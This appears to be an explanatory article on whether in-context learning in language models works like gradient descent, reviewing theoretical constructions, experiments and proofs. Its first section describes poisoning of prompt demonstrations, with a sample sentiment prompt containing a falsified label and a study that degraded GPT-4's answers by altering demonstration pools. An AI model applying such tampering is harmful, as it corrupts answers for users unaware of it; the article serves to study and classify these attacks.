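# In-context learning as gradient descent, and whether prompt examples count as training data

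## Prompt examples, training and the question of classification

In-context learning occurs when a language model performs better on a task because its input includes worked examples, while the model itself stays unchanged. Researchers disagree about what happens inside the model. Some argue that it in effect runs gradient descent, the standard training procedure for neural networks, on the examples. Others argue that it does something different, such as recognising a task from its training. The disagreement also matters for security, because tampering with the examples can change the model's answers, and security researchers use different names for tampering with training data and tampering with a finished model's input.

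A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues by computing a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. The software around it picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. The calculation depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. The text that a user or an application sends to the model is the prompt, and the single computation that turns a prompt into an output is a forward pass. A forward pass uses the weights but does not change them.

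A prompt may contain only an instruction. It may also contain demonstrations, which are worked examples that each give an input and its answer, followed by a query, the new input that the model has to answer. The term "in-context learning" comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which presented OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. The practice was slightly older, and the paper credits earlier work with a first attempt. Brown and colleagues described two loops. In the outer loop, training, the model acquires a broad set of skills. In the inner loop, which runs within a forward pass, it uses those skills to adapt to the task in the prompt or to recognise it. They called the inner loop in-context learning.

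They also compared prompts with no demonstrations (zero-shot), one (one-shot) and as many as would fit (few-shot), which for GPT-3 usually meant 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no demonstrations to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. On LAMBADA, however, which asks for the last word of a passage, one demonstration lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.5%, while a larger number raised it to 86.4%. Brown and colleagues suggested that the model might need several examples to recognise the test's unusual fill-in-the-blank format.

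### A sentiment prompt and a falsified label

Suppose that a film website wants to sort reviews into positive and negative ones. It could send a language model this prompt:

```
Label each review as positive or negative.

Review: A warm, funny film with a superb cast.
Label: positive

Review: Two hours of noise and no plot.
Label: negative

Review: Dull from the first scene to the last.
Label: negative

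Review: I wanted my money back.
Label:
```

The first three reviews are demonstrations and the fourth is the query. A capable model will continue the text with "negative". It may well do so without the demonstrations, since the instruction alone describes the task. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, measured the difference demonstrations make to a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. On SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews, the model scored 90.4% with no demonstrations and 92.5% with eight. Demonstrations helped far more on a task the model did badly without them. Its accuracy at deciding whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing rose from 40.6% to 78.4%.

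Now suppose that the website draws its demonstrations from a file of labelled reviews, and that an outsider who has gained access to the file changes one entry. The model receives this instead:

```
Label each review as positive or negative.

Review: A warm, funny film with a superb cast.
Label: positive

Review: Two hours of noise and no plot.
Label: negative

Review: Dull from the first scene to the last.
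Label: positive

Review: I wanted my money back.
Label:
```

The third label is false. The outsider has not touched the weights, the instruction or the query, and the person who wrote the query may not know that anything is wrong. *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker in a similar position, who controls part of the pool from which prompts draw their examples but does not know which model will answer, how many examples each prompt will contain or what the queries will be. This attacker leaves the labels alone and makes subtler changes to the wording of the example inputs, such as swapping in synonyms or changing single characters. The attack lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about 10 percent.

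The altered prompt still contains both labels. If the outsider had made all three labels "positive", the prompt would have been a poor test of how a model responds to one wrong example among right ones, because a separate effect occurs when every demonstration has the same label. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports that accuracy fell to 12% or less under that condition in models of 0.8 to 8 billion weights.

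One false label in three may well leave the answer unchanged, but false labels can lower accuracy substantially. Krishna Kumar also ran prompts in which every label was flipped. On sentiment tasks, one such demonstration lowered the Llama model's accuracy by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40, to 47.4% on SST-2. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports a closer parallel, with true and false labels mixed in one prompt. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, received 16 demonstrations for each of the two sentiment labels, and its accuracy fell sharply as the share of false labels grew. Neither experiment measured the effect of a single false label among three.

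### Gradient descent on a straight line

Asking whether a model learns from demonstrations as a training procedure would requires a specific procedure for comparison. The usual choice is fitting a straight line, partly because it is simple and partly because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, many theoretical papers on in-context learning study prompts generated by a hidden linear rule.

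A simple example is a model with a single weight, $W$, which predicts $y = Wx$. Its three training examples pair the inputs 1, 2 and 3 with the answers 3, 6 and 9. A person can easily see that $W$ should be 3, but gradient descent has to reach that value by adjusting $W$ based on the model's errors. If $W$ starts at 0, the model initially predicts 0 for every input.

The first step is to put a number on how wrong the model is. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, use the squared error, which for $N$ examples and a single weight is

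$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i - y_i)^2 .$$

The error is the sum of the squared differences between the predictions and the right answers, divided by twice the number of examples. The 2 only makes the next formula tidier. With $W = 0$, the differences (prediction minus right answer) are −3, −6 and −9, so the error is 126/6, or 21.

The gradient is the rate at which this error changes as $W$ changes:

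$$\frac{dL}{dW} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i - y_i)\,x_i .$$

Each example contributes its difference multiplied by its input, and the gradient is the average of these contributions. Here they are −3, −12 and −27, so the gradient is −14. The minus sign means that the error falls as $W$ rises. Gradient descent therefore moves $W$ against the gradient:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \eta\,\frac{dL}{dW} .$$

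The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If it is too small, training takes many steps, and if it is too large, $W$ overshoots the best value. With $\eta = 0.1$, the update gives $W = 0 - 0.1 \times (-14) = 1.4$, and the error drops from 21 to about 6. A second update brings $W$ to about 2.15, and further updates bring it arbitrarily close to 3. Developers train large language models on the same principle, but with billions of weights, an error that measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and refinements of the update rule.

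A false label harms the model's predictions through the same formula. If an outsider changes the third answer from 9 to −9, the contributions at $W = 0$ become −3, −12 and +27, the gradient becomes +4, and the first update moves $W$ to −0.4. For a new input of 4, where the right answer is 12, the model predicts 5.6 after one update on the correct examples and −1.6 after one update on the falsified set. More training does not fix this, because $W$ settles near −0.86, the value that best fits the two true examples and the false one together. The false example has such a large effect because there are only three examples and it has the largest input.

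### Training and prompting side by side

The same three pairs could also go into a prompt, as "1 → 3, 2 → 6, 3 → 9, 4 →". A language model that continues with 12 has made use of the examples, but no weight has moved. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, set out the two procedures in matching notation. Write $M_{\Theta_0}$ for a model with the weights $\Theta_0$ that its original training produced, $S_1, \dots, S_N$ for the demonstrations and $x$ for the query. Prompting computes

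$$M_{\Theta_0}(S_1, S_2, \dots, S_N, x),$$

that is, the old weights applied to the demonstrations and the query together. Gradient descent first uses the demonstrations to turn $\Theta_0$ into new weights $\Theta_1$, and then computes

$$M_{\Theta_1}(x),$$

the new weights applied to the query alone. After training, the developer could delete the examples and the model would keep whatever it had gained from them. After a prompt, nothing remains in the model, and the next prompt has to supply the examples again.

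The falsified review has different effects depending on how the website uses it. If the website trains the model further on its file (fine-tuning), the false label influences the weights. Every later user gets the changed model, including users whose prompts contain no examples. Correcting the file afterwards leaves the model unchanged, so the website has to train it again or go back to an earlier copy. If the website only puts the reviews into prompts, the false label affects only the answers to those prompts. Once someone corrects the file, the next forward pass uses the same weights as before the attack, and its prompt contains only true labels. One false label in a shared file can still reach many users, since many prompts may draw on the file, but only as text in those prompts.

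Prompts also contain fewer examples, a few dozen compared with the thousands or tens of thousands that Brown and colleagues give as typical for fine-tuning. One false example is a tiny fraction of a fine-tuning dataset but can be a sizeable fraction of the demonstrations in a prompt, so an attacker who wants to spoil a particular answer may need to falsify far fewer examples in a prompt.

### Two questions

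This leaves open whether the model, while computing its answer, uses the demonstrations as a training procedure would use its data. The name "in-context learning" does not settle the question, because Brown and colleagues wrote that their terms were agnostic about whether a model learns a new task from scratch when it receives the prompt or recognises patterns from its training. They suspected that the answer varies by task. A model probably learns to use an invented word from the prompt, but it must have learned to translate during training, and the demonstrations only indicate that translation is wanted.

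Von Oswald and colleagues proposed the bolder hypothesis that the forward pass itself carries out gradient-based optimisation, on an error that the model constructs from the examples in the prompt. They showed that one simplified layer of attention (the component that relates the parts of a text to each other) can reproduce the update described above for fitting a line. They therefore use "training data" and "in-context data" interchangeably in their setting. They also warned that their findings probably explain only a limited part of a complex process. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) uses a different method to reach the related result that a forward pass with the examples in the prompt gives the same output as a forward pass without them in a model with suitably altered weights.

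Shen and colleagues object that such arguments conflate the claim that there exist weights with which a model performs gradient descent on its prompt with the claim that training on ordinary text produces such weights. They regard the second claim as an open hypothesis. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of theories of language models, also treat the mechanism as unresolved. One difficulty they cite is an experiment by Min and colleagues on 12 models, in which replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance only marginally. Scrambling the answers in the line-fitting example would ruin the fit, because the answers carry all the information about $W$. In a sentiment prompt, the reviews, the layout and the list of permitted labels also carry information. The result therefore counts against the idea that the model fits the pairs from scratch,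 but less clearly against milder versions of the hypothesis.

The first question is whether the model learns from demonstrations as a training procedure would. The second is whether the answer determines how to classify the falsified label. Poisoning, also called a causative attack, alters the training process by influencing the training data. Evasion, the main form of exploratory attack, uses a crafted input to make the trained model give a wrong answer, without affecting its training.

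Usage in the field does not settle the case. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's terminology, classifies attacks partly by the stage of a system's life at which they occur, and the false review arrives after training has ended. Yet He and colleagues call attacks on demonstrations data poisoning, while stating that in-context learning does not change the model's parameters. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) does the same, and adds that established defences may work poorly against these attacks because the attacks occur when the model answers and do not change its weights.

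One could argue that the attack is "poisoning" because, if the forward pass really performs gradient descent on the demonstrations, they are its training data, and the false review misdirects it as the −9 misdirected $W$. One could also argue that the false review is just another misleading input to a finished model, because the weights are the same before and after. Both arguments assume that the classification depends on the mechanism inside the model. It might instead depend on things that one can establish without looking inside, such as who was able to change the examples, what the website was using them for and how long the effect lasts. In that case, the website's operators could classify the attack without settling the dispute about gradient descent.

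## How one attention layer can perform a step of gradient descent

To support their hypothesis, von Oswald and colleagues choose the weights of a single attention layer so that its answer to a query is exactly the answer a linear model would give after one step of gradient descent on the demonstrations. This proves that such weights exist, but not that training produces them. Several groups have therefore studied which weights training produces, mostly in small models trained only on regression problems, where the task is to predict numbers from other numbers.

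### Attention with and without the softmax

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. An attention layer updates each vector with information from the others. It multiplies the vector $e_i$ of every token by three weight matrices, which gives a key $k_i = W_K e_i$, a value $v_i = W_V e_i$ and a query vector $q_i = W_Q e_i$. The query vector should not be confused with the query at the end of a prompt, since every token has a query vector. To update token $j$, the layer takes the dot product of $q_j$ with every key, and these scores determine how much of each value goes into the update:

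$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\sum_i \mathrm{softmax}(k_1\cdot q_j,\, k_2\cdot q_j,\, \dots)_i\; v_i .$$

The softmax exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentiated scores, giving positive proportions that add up to one. The projection matrix $P$ transforms the combined values before the layer adds them to the token. Full-size models run several such operations, called heads, in parallel in each layer.

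Linear attention leaves out the softmax and uses the raw scores:

$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\sum_i (k_i\cdot q_j)\, v_i .$$

A small example shows how softmax attention differs from linear attention, which omits the softmax. Suppose two tokens have keys 1 and 2 and values 2 and 4, and the query is 3. The scores are 3 and 6. The softmax turns these into weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, which give an output of about 3.9. Linear attention uses the scores directly and gives 3·2 + 6·4 = 30. If the query is −3 instead, softmax attention gives about 2.1 and linear attention gives −30. Softmax attention always returns a weighted average of the values, whereas the output of linear attention scales with the query, including its sign. The predictions of a linear model $Wx$ scale with $x$ in the same way, which is why the proof is simplest for linear attention.

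### From a change of weights to a change of targets

With vectors as inputs and answers, $W$ becomes a matrix, and the error and the update from the line-fitting example become

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Wx_i - y_i\rVert^2, \qquad \Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i - y_i)\,x_i^{T}.$$

An attention layer cannot apply this update to its own weights during a forward pass. Von Oswald and colleagues get around this by rearranging the error after the step:

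$$L(W+\Delta W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert (W+\Delta W)x_i - y_i\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Wx_i - (y_i - \Delta W x_i)\rVert^2 .$$

Changing the weights by $\Delta W$ has the same effect on the error as keeping the weights and subtracting $\Delta W x_i$ from each target $y_i$. In the earlier example, the first update moved $W$ from 0 to 1.4 while the targets stayed at 3, 6 and 9. Leaving $W$ at 0 and lowering the targets to 1.6, 3.2 and 4.8 gives the same error. An attention layer can make this second kind of update because the targets are part of the prompt, although *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning* (2023) calls this view unnatural to work with.

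The amount to subtract from target $j$ is

$$\Delta W x_j = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i - y_i)\,(x_i\cdot x_j).$$

Each term is a vector (the error on demonstration $i$) multiplied by a number (the dot product of two inputs). Linear attention has the same form, with the error as the value, $x_i$ as the key and $x_j$ as the query vector. It remains to find matrices that extract these quantities. Let each token hold a demonstration's input and target together, $e_i = (x_i, y_i)$, and let $W_0$ be the starting weights of the linear model. The construction is

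$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ W_0 & -I\end{pmatrix},\qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N}\,I .$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The key and query matrices keep the input and discard the target. The value matrix computes $W_0x_i - y_i$, and the projection matrix supplies the step size. With these matrices, linear attention leaves the input $x_j$ as it is and changes only the target:

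$$y_j \;\leftarrow\; y_j + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_0x_i - y_i)\,(x_i\cdot x_j) \;=\; y_j - \Delta W x_j .$$

This is Proposition 1 of the paper. The query has no target, so its token holds $-W_0x$ in the target's place. The layer changes this to $-(W_0+\Delta W)x$. Reversing the sign gives the linear model's prediction after one step of gradient descent.

### Two demonstrations worked both ways

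Take the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3, with $W = 0$ and $\eta = 0.4$. Gradient descent computes

$$\Delta W = -\frac{0.4}{2}\big[(0-2)\cdot 1 + (0-4)\cdot 2\big] = 0.2\,(2+8) = 2,$$

so the new weight is 2 and the answer is 2·3 = 6.

The attention layer receives the tokens (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 0). The keys of the two demonstrations are 1 and 2, their values are −2 and −4, and the query vector of the last token is 3. The scores are therefore 3 and 6. After the projection and the change of sign, the answer is

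$$0.2\,(2\cdot 3 + 4\cdot 6) = 6 .$$

Both calculations add up the same products, but they multiply the factors in a different order. Gradient descent multiplies each demonstration's input by its target, adds up the results to get a weight, and then applies that weight to the query. Attention first multiplies each demonstration's input by the query. The two methods agree even when the answer is wrong. The step size of 0.4 happens to fit these two points perfectly, but with $\eta = 0.1$ both methods give 1.5.

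The weight that moves from 0 to 2 belongs to a small linear model that the layer never stores, not to the transformer itself. With $W_0 = 0$, the layer uses only the sum of the products $y_ix_i$ from the demonstrations, which here is 10. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes this as aggregating the context into a statistic and then combining it with the query. The demonstrations (1, 10) and (2, 0) have the same sum and so lead to the same answer of 6, although no line through the origin fits them both. One false label changes the sum, and therefore the answer, in the same way whether the answer is computed by the gradient step or the attention layer.

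Von Oswald and colleagues point out that such a layer can also be accurately described as performing kernel smoothing, because one step of gradient descent from $W_0 = 0$ is a form of it. Kernel smoothing is an old statistical method that predicts by adding up known targets, each weighted by how similar its input is to the new one. They regard this description as too limited because it is based on a single layer. In a deeper model, later layers can work on the error left by earlier ones, as further steps of gradient descent would.

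The construction requires attention without a softmax and tokens that each hold both an input and its target. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) restates the proof and also assumes a starting weight of zero. It notes that practical transformers violate these assumptions and warns against using the construction to explain their behavior.

### A construction for standard transformers

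Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, reached a similar result in parallel for a more realistic architecture. Their transformer keeps the softmax and the feed-forward networks that process each token after attention, and its inputs and targets occupy separate tokens. They showed that a single layer can copy numbers between tokens, and multiply, divide or linearly combine them. They then chained these operations into a step of gradient descent. The model computes its prediction for a demonstration, subtracts the target, multiplies the difference by the input, adjusts a weight vector held in its intermediate results and applies the new vector to the query. For inputs with $d$ dimensions, one step on one demonstration takes a fixed number of layers and vectors of length proportional to $d$.

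A second proof in the same paper covers an algorithm other than gradient descent. Ridge regression finds the best linear fit subject to a penalty on large weights, and a formula gives its solution directly. Akyürek and colleagues showed that a transformer can update this solution to include one more example, again with a fixed number of layers but with vectors whose length grows with $d^2$. Transformers can therefore carry out at least two quite different procedures for the same problem, so a proof that they can perform one is weak evidence that a trained model uses it. Akyürek and colleagues say that their proofs give upper bounds on the transformer size needed to implement each algorithm, "though not necessarily learn" it.

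### What training finds

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention to see whether it would arrive at their construction. Their set-up resembles that of *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), which trained transformers on prompts generated by random linear functions. For each prompt, Von Oswald and colleagues drew a new hidden rule $W$ from a normal distribution and ten new ten-dimensional inputs with entries between −1 and 1. The layer received the ten examples and a query, and was trained to minimise the squared error of its answer to the query. For comparison, they took the constructed layer with $W_0 = 0$ and gave it the learning rate that worked best across 10,000 problems.

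On 10,000 further problems, the two layers made almost the same predictions, which changed in almost the same way when the query changed. Two different algorithms could still agree that closely, so the researchers also compared the weights. After a simple rescaling, the trained matrices matched the construction, and a layer with the average of the two sets of weights had the same error as either. Both layers also became less accurate in the same way when the inputs were larger than in training, which would not have happened with an exact method. Ten examples in ten dimensions determine the hidden rule completely, so least squares (the exact best fit, without a penalty) recovers it at any scale, whereas a gradient step with a fixed learning rate overshoots on large inputs.

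The match with plain gradient descent did not survive in deeper models. The construction can be stacked, so that $K$ layers perform $K$ steps, but trained models with several layers generally had lower errors than $K$ steps of plain gradient descent. Their behaviour fitted a variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++, in which each layer also transforms the inputs:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma XX^{T})\,x_j ,$$

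where the columns of $X$ are the demonstrations' inputs and $\gamma$ is a small number. This corrects for curvature. Gradient descent is slow when the error rises steeply in some directions and gently in others, because a learning rate small enough for the steep directions makes little progress in the gentle ones. The transformation shrinks the inputs most in the steep directions. A direction with curvature $\lambda$ ends up with curvature $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$, so with $\gamma = 0.1$, curvatures of 5 and 1 become 1.25 and 0.81, and the ratio between them falls from 5 to about 1.5. Models trained with 25 examples per prompt had learned a $\gamma$ of 0.099.

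GD++ matched both the predictions and the weights of a model that applied the same layer twice. For a model with five different layers, the researchers had to fit a separate learning rate and $\gamma$ for each layer. The predictions then agreed almost perfectly, but averaging the two sets of weights increased the error. The evidence for the five-layer model is weaker because it rests only on matching predictions, and that match required fitting ten parameters.

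Von Oswald and colleagues also relaxed two of their assumptions. When inputs and targets came in separate tokens, as they do in text, a model with two attention layers matched only one step of gradient descent. Its first layer appeared to copy each target into the token of its input, leaving the second layer to perform the step. The first layer needed a softmax to train successfully. When the task was to fit sine waves, which a straight line cannot fit, a feed-forward network before the attention layer transformed the data, and the result closely resembled one gradient step on a linear model of the transformed data.

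Akyürek and colleagues trained standard transformers on linear problems and found that the algorithm the models most resembled depended on their number of layers. One-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, although the fit was poor. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and models with eight or more were closest to least squares. On problems with eight input dimensions, their main model, which had 16 layers, made predictions very close to those of least squares and much further from those of a single gradient step. When the researchers added noise to the targets, the model matched the ridge regression that was statistically optimal for that amount of noise.

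This does not settle which algorithm the deep models use, since gradient descent from zero also reaches the least-squares solution if it runs for long enough. Akyürek and colleagues trained small auxiliary networks to read particular quantities from the model's intermediate results. The sum of the products $y_ix_i$ became readable at about layer 7 and the fitted weights at about layer 12. Both gradient descent and ridge regression would compute the sum first, so the order does not distinguish between them. *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent* (Xie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) cites later work by Giannou and colleagues and by Fu and colleagues in which successive layers of deep models improved their answers at a rate closer to that of Newton's method. This faster procedure uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope.

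### Proofs about the training objective

Experiments show what training found in particular runs. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved which weights are best for the training objective itself. They assumed linear attention, a hidden rule drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, normally distributed inputs, targets without noise, and training that minimises the average squared error on the query over all such prompts. For one layer, the global minimum (the lowest error that any weights can achieve) performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent:

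$$w \leftarrow w - A\,\nabla L(w).$$

The matrix $A$ replaces the single learning rate and allows larger steps in some directions than in others. If the inputs vary equally and independently in all $d$ directions, $A$ reduces to an ordinary learning rate, which is $n/(n+d+1)$ for $n$ demonstrations by Ahn and colleagues' formula. Training fixes this value, so the layer cannot adjust it to a particular prompt. In one dimension with two demonstrations, the learning rate that is best on average is 0.5. The best rate for the two points in the example above is 0.4, so a perfectly trained layer would answer 7.5 instead of the correct 6.

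The proofs become weaker as the models become deeper:

| Layers | Weights allowed | Inputs | Hidden rule | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Any | $\mathcal{N}(0,\Sigma)$ | $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$ | A global minimum performs one preconditioned step |
| Two | Layers may change only the targets; symmetric matrices | $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$ | $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$ | Among such models, a global minimum performs two steps, with a separate step size for each input coordinate |
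| Any number | Layers may change only the targets | $\mathcal{N}(0,\Sigma)$ | $\mathcal{N}(0,\Sigma^{-1})$ | A critical point performs one preconditioned step per layer |
| Any number | Layers may also transform the inputs | $\mathcal{N}(0,\Sigma)$ | $\mathcal{N}(0,\Sigma^{-1})$ | A critical point performs a similar algorithm, which is GD++ when $\Sigma = I$ |

In the table, $\mathcal{N}(0,\Sigma)$ is a normal distribution with mean zero, where $\Sigma$ describes how the entries vary together. A critical point is a set of weights at which the gradient of the training error is zero. Training can stop there even though better weights may exist. In experiments with three layers, Ahn and colleagues found that trained models had the predicted structure and an error close to zero, which suggests that these critical points may be global minima.

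A proof about the global minimum does not guarantee that training reaches it. According to Ahn and colleagues, *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) proves that, for one layer of linear attention, gradient descent on the layer's weights converges to the same optimum that they identified. This is the most complete result in the area, since it covers what the layer can compute, which computation is optimal and which one training produces. Ahn and colleagues treat the product of the key and query matrices as a single matrix. In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) note that practical models are closer to having two separate matrices, and they study training in both cases.

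The number of layers limits the number of steps in all these results. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) examines a way around this limit, in which the model generates intermediate results before its final answer. The task also differs, because the model has to output the hidden weights instead of an answer to one query.

### Softmax attention and classification

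Most language models use softmax attention and choose among tokens, so a proof about linear attention and numerical targets does not directly describe them. In experiments by von Oswald and colleagues, a single softmax head could not match a gradient step on the regression problems. Two heads did much better, because the second learned to cancel most of the distortion that the softmax introduced in the first, but they still had difficulty matching the gradient step's error.

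Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, found a closer match by changing both the task and the version of gradient descent. In their task, the model assigns a point on a sphere to one of several classes, given labelled points as demonstrations. They proved that linear attention can perform one ordinary gradient step from zero weights on the usual classification loss. Softmax attention can perform a step of kernel gradient descent, which works like the update above but replaces the dot product $x_i\cdot x$ with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The value of their kernel falls as the inputs get farther apart, which lets the model draw curved boundaries between classes.

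If all inputs have length one, this kernel is proportional to $e^{x_i\cdot x/\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the similarity falls off. The softmax exponentiates its scores in the same way. The prediction for a query $x$ is then

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}\left( c\,\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, \frac{e^{x_i\cdot x/\sigma^2}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{x_k\cdot x/\sigma^2}} \right),$$

where $y_i$ marks the class of demonstration $i$ and $c$ is a constant. Each demonstration votes for its own class, and those most similar to the query count most. The outer softmax only turns the totals into probabilities. The division inside the brackets is not part of ordinary kernel gradient descent, and Dragutinović and colleagues interpret it as a learning rate that adapts to the context. It is lower when many demonstrations lie close to the query.

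Models trained on this task behaved much like the constructed ones, and softmax attention outperformed linear attention in the harder settings. However, the adaptive learning rate makes the comparison with training less exact because it depends on the query. A developer who trains a classifier sets the learning rate without knowing the query and gets one model for all later inputs. Here, two queries that follow the same demonstrations receive steps of different sizes.

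### The starting point

Gradient descent also needs a starting weight. Zero is a sensible choice if the hidden rules in training are scattered around zero, as they are in the experiments and proofs above. If they are scattered around 5 instead, gradient descent should start from a weight of 5, so that its answer to the query 3 before seeing any demonstrations is 15, the best guess at that point. A linear attention layer cannot start from 15 if the query's token contains a zero where the answer belongs, because everything the layer adds to that token is a sum over the demonstrations.

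Xie and colleagues studied this case for one layer of linear attention, with normally distributed inputs and noiseless targets. They show that when the average hidden rule is not zero, the layer cannot in general reproduce one step of gradient descent, however many heads it has. Adding heads lowers the achievable error only until there are $d+1$, and a gap remained in their experiments. They also present a theorem that, as the number of demonstrations tends to infinity, no setting of the weights makes the gradient of the training error zero. This is hard to reconcile with a simple calculation showing that, for inputs like theirs, the average of $y_i(x_i\cdot x)$ approaches the right answer as demonstrations accumulate, whatever the average rule is, so the starting point should matter less and less. The case for a gap is much clearer for prompts of limited length.

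They fix this by placing an initial guess in the query's token and learning during training how that guess depends on the query. A single head can then reproduce the gradient step exactly. They prove that, in the limit of many demonstrations, these weights are a critical point of the training error, and they conjecture that this point is the global minimum. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) proves that several layers of linear attention can perform several preconditioned steps from any starting weights, whereas Ahn and colleagues' multi-layer result starts from zero.

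Xie and colleagues also tested the idea on two pretrained language models, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, by having them rate how similar two sentences are. The models consistently made smaller errors when the prompt included an explicit initial guess. A good initial guess would help many kinds of predictor, so this improvement doesn't show that the models were using gradient descent. Shen and colleagues also dispute that results from models trained on regression carry over to models trained on ordinary text.

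## Rewriting any context as a change of weights

The constructions in the previous section apply to small models whose attention weights researchers chose by hand or trained on regression. Other researchers claim that context acts like fine-tuning in full transformers too. On this view, a model with some text in its prompt gives the same output as it would without that text but with different weights. The equality is exact under very mild conditions, but it holds whether or not the model learns anything from the text.

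### The dual form of attention

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made an early version of this claim about ordinary pretrained language models. They started from an older observation about linear layers trained by gradient descent. Each training example changes the layer's weight matrix by $e_i x_i'^{T}$, where $x_i'$ is the example's input and $e_i$ is an error signal that depends on how wrong the layer's output was. For a new input $x$, the trained layer therefore computes

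$$(W_0+\Delta W)\,x = W_0x + \sum_i e_i\,(x_i'^{T}x).$$

The sum has the form of linear attention, with the error signals as values and the training inputs as keys. Dai and colleagues applied the same rearrangement in reverse. They dropped the softmax from an attention layer and separated the contribution of the query's own tokens from that of the demonstrations' tokens $x_i'$:

$$W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}\,q + \sum_i (W_Vx_i')(W_Kx_i')^{T}q = (W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}+\Delta W_{\mathrm{ICL}})\,q .$$

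Here $q$ is the query vector and $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}\,q$ is the output without demonstrations. Dai and colleagues describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning, and call the values $W_Vx_i'$ "meta-gradients" because these values appear where the error signals would.

In the earlier example with keys 1 and 2 and values 2 and 4, the products of keys and values add up to 10, so linear attention multiplies every query by a weight of 10. Matching softmax attention would take a weight of about 1.3 for the query 3 and −0.7 for the query −3, so no single weight reproduces both outputs. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that standard attention may work in a more complicated way than their simplified version.

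*Gradient descent in activation space*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that this relabelling works for any attention layer. In training, an error signal comes from comparing a prediction with the right answer. The value $W_Vx_i'$ involves such a comparison only if the weights happen to produce one, as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction. $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}$ is also not a stored weight matrix that the demonstrations modify, since the formula builds it from the query's tokens.

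Dai and colleagues also compared prompting with actual fine-tuning in two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, on six classification tasks. To make the fine-tuning resemble prompting as closely as possible, they changed only the key and value matrices and used each demonstration once, in the order of the prompt. Of the queries that fine-tuning corrected, prompting also corrected 86% in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one. The two methods changed the attention outputs in somewhat similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.19 and 0.23 (identical directions would give 1), while random changes gave about 0.

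The LessWrong essay points out that two changes that both improve performance may resemble each other more than they resemble noise, whatever the mechanism. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) reports similarity scores about as high in untrained models. Fine-tuning and prompting also produce very different accuracies. On SST-2, fine-tuning on the demonstrations raised the smaller model's accuracy from 70.5% to 73.9%, while prompting with them raised it to 92.7%.

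### An exact identity

Dherin and colleagues keep the softmax and locate the change of weights in the feed-forward network instead. In a transformer, an attention layer and the feed-forward network after it form a block. The network first multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a fixed vector $b$, called a bias. If $C$ is the context, $x$ is the last token and $A(C,x)$ is the attention output for that token, the block computes

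$$T_W(C,x) = f\big(W A(C,x) + b\big),$$

where $f$ is the rest of the network.

Suppose that someone deletes a piece $Y$ of the context, such as one of the film reviews. Let $a$ be the attention output without $Y$, and let $\delta$ be the difference that $Y$ makes, so that the output with the full context is $a+\delta$. Dherin and colleagues' Theorem 2.3 gives a change of weights that compensates exactly for the deletion:

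$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{T}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}.$$

The proof takes one line. Since $a^Ta = \lVert a\rVert^2$,

$$(W+\Delta W)\,a = Wa + W\delta\,\frac{a^Ta}{\lVert a\rVert^2} = W(a+\delta).$$

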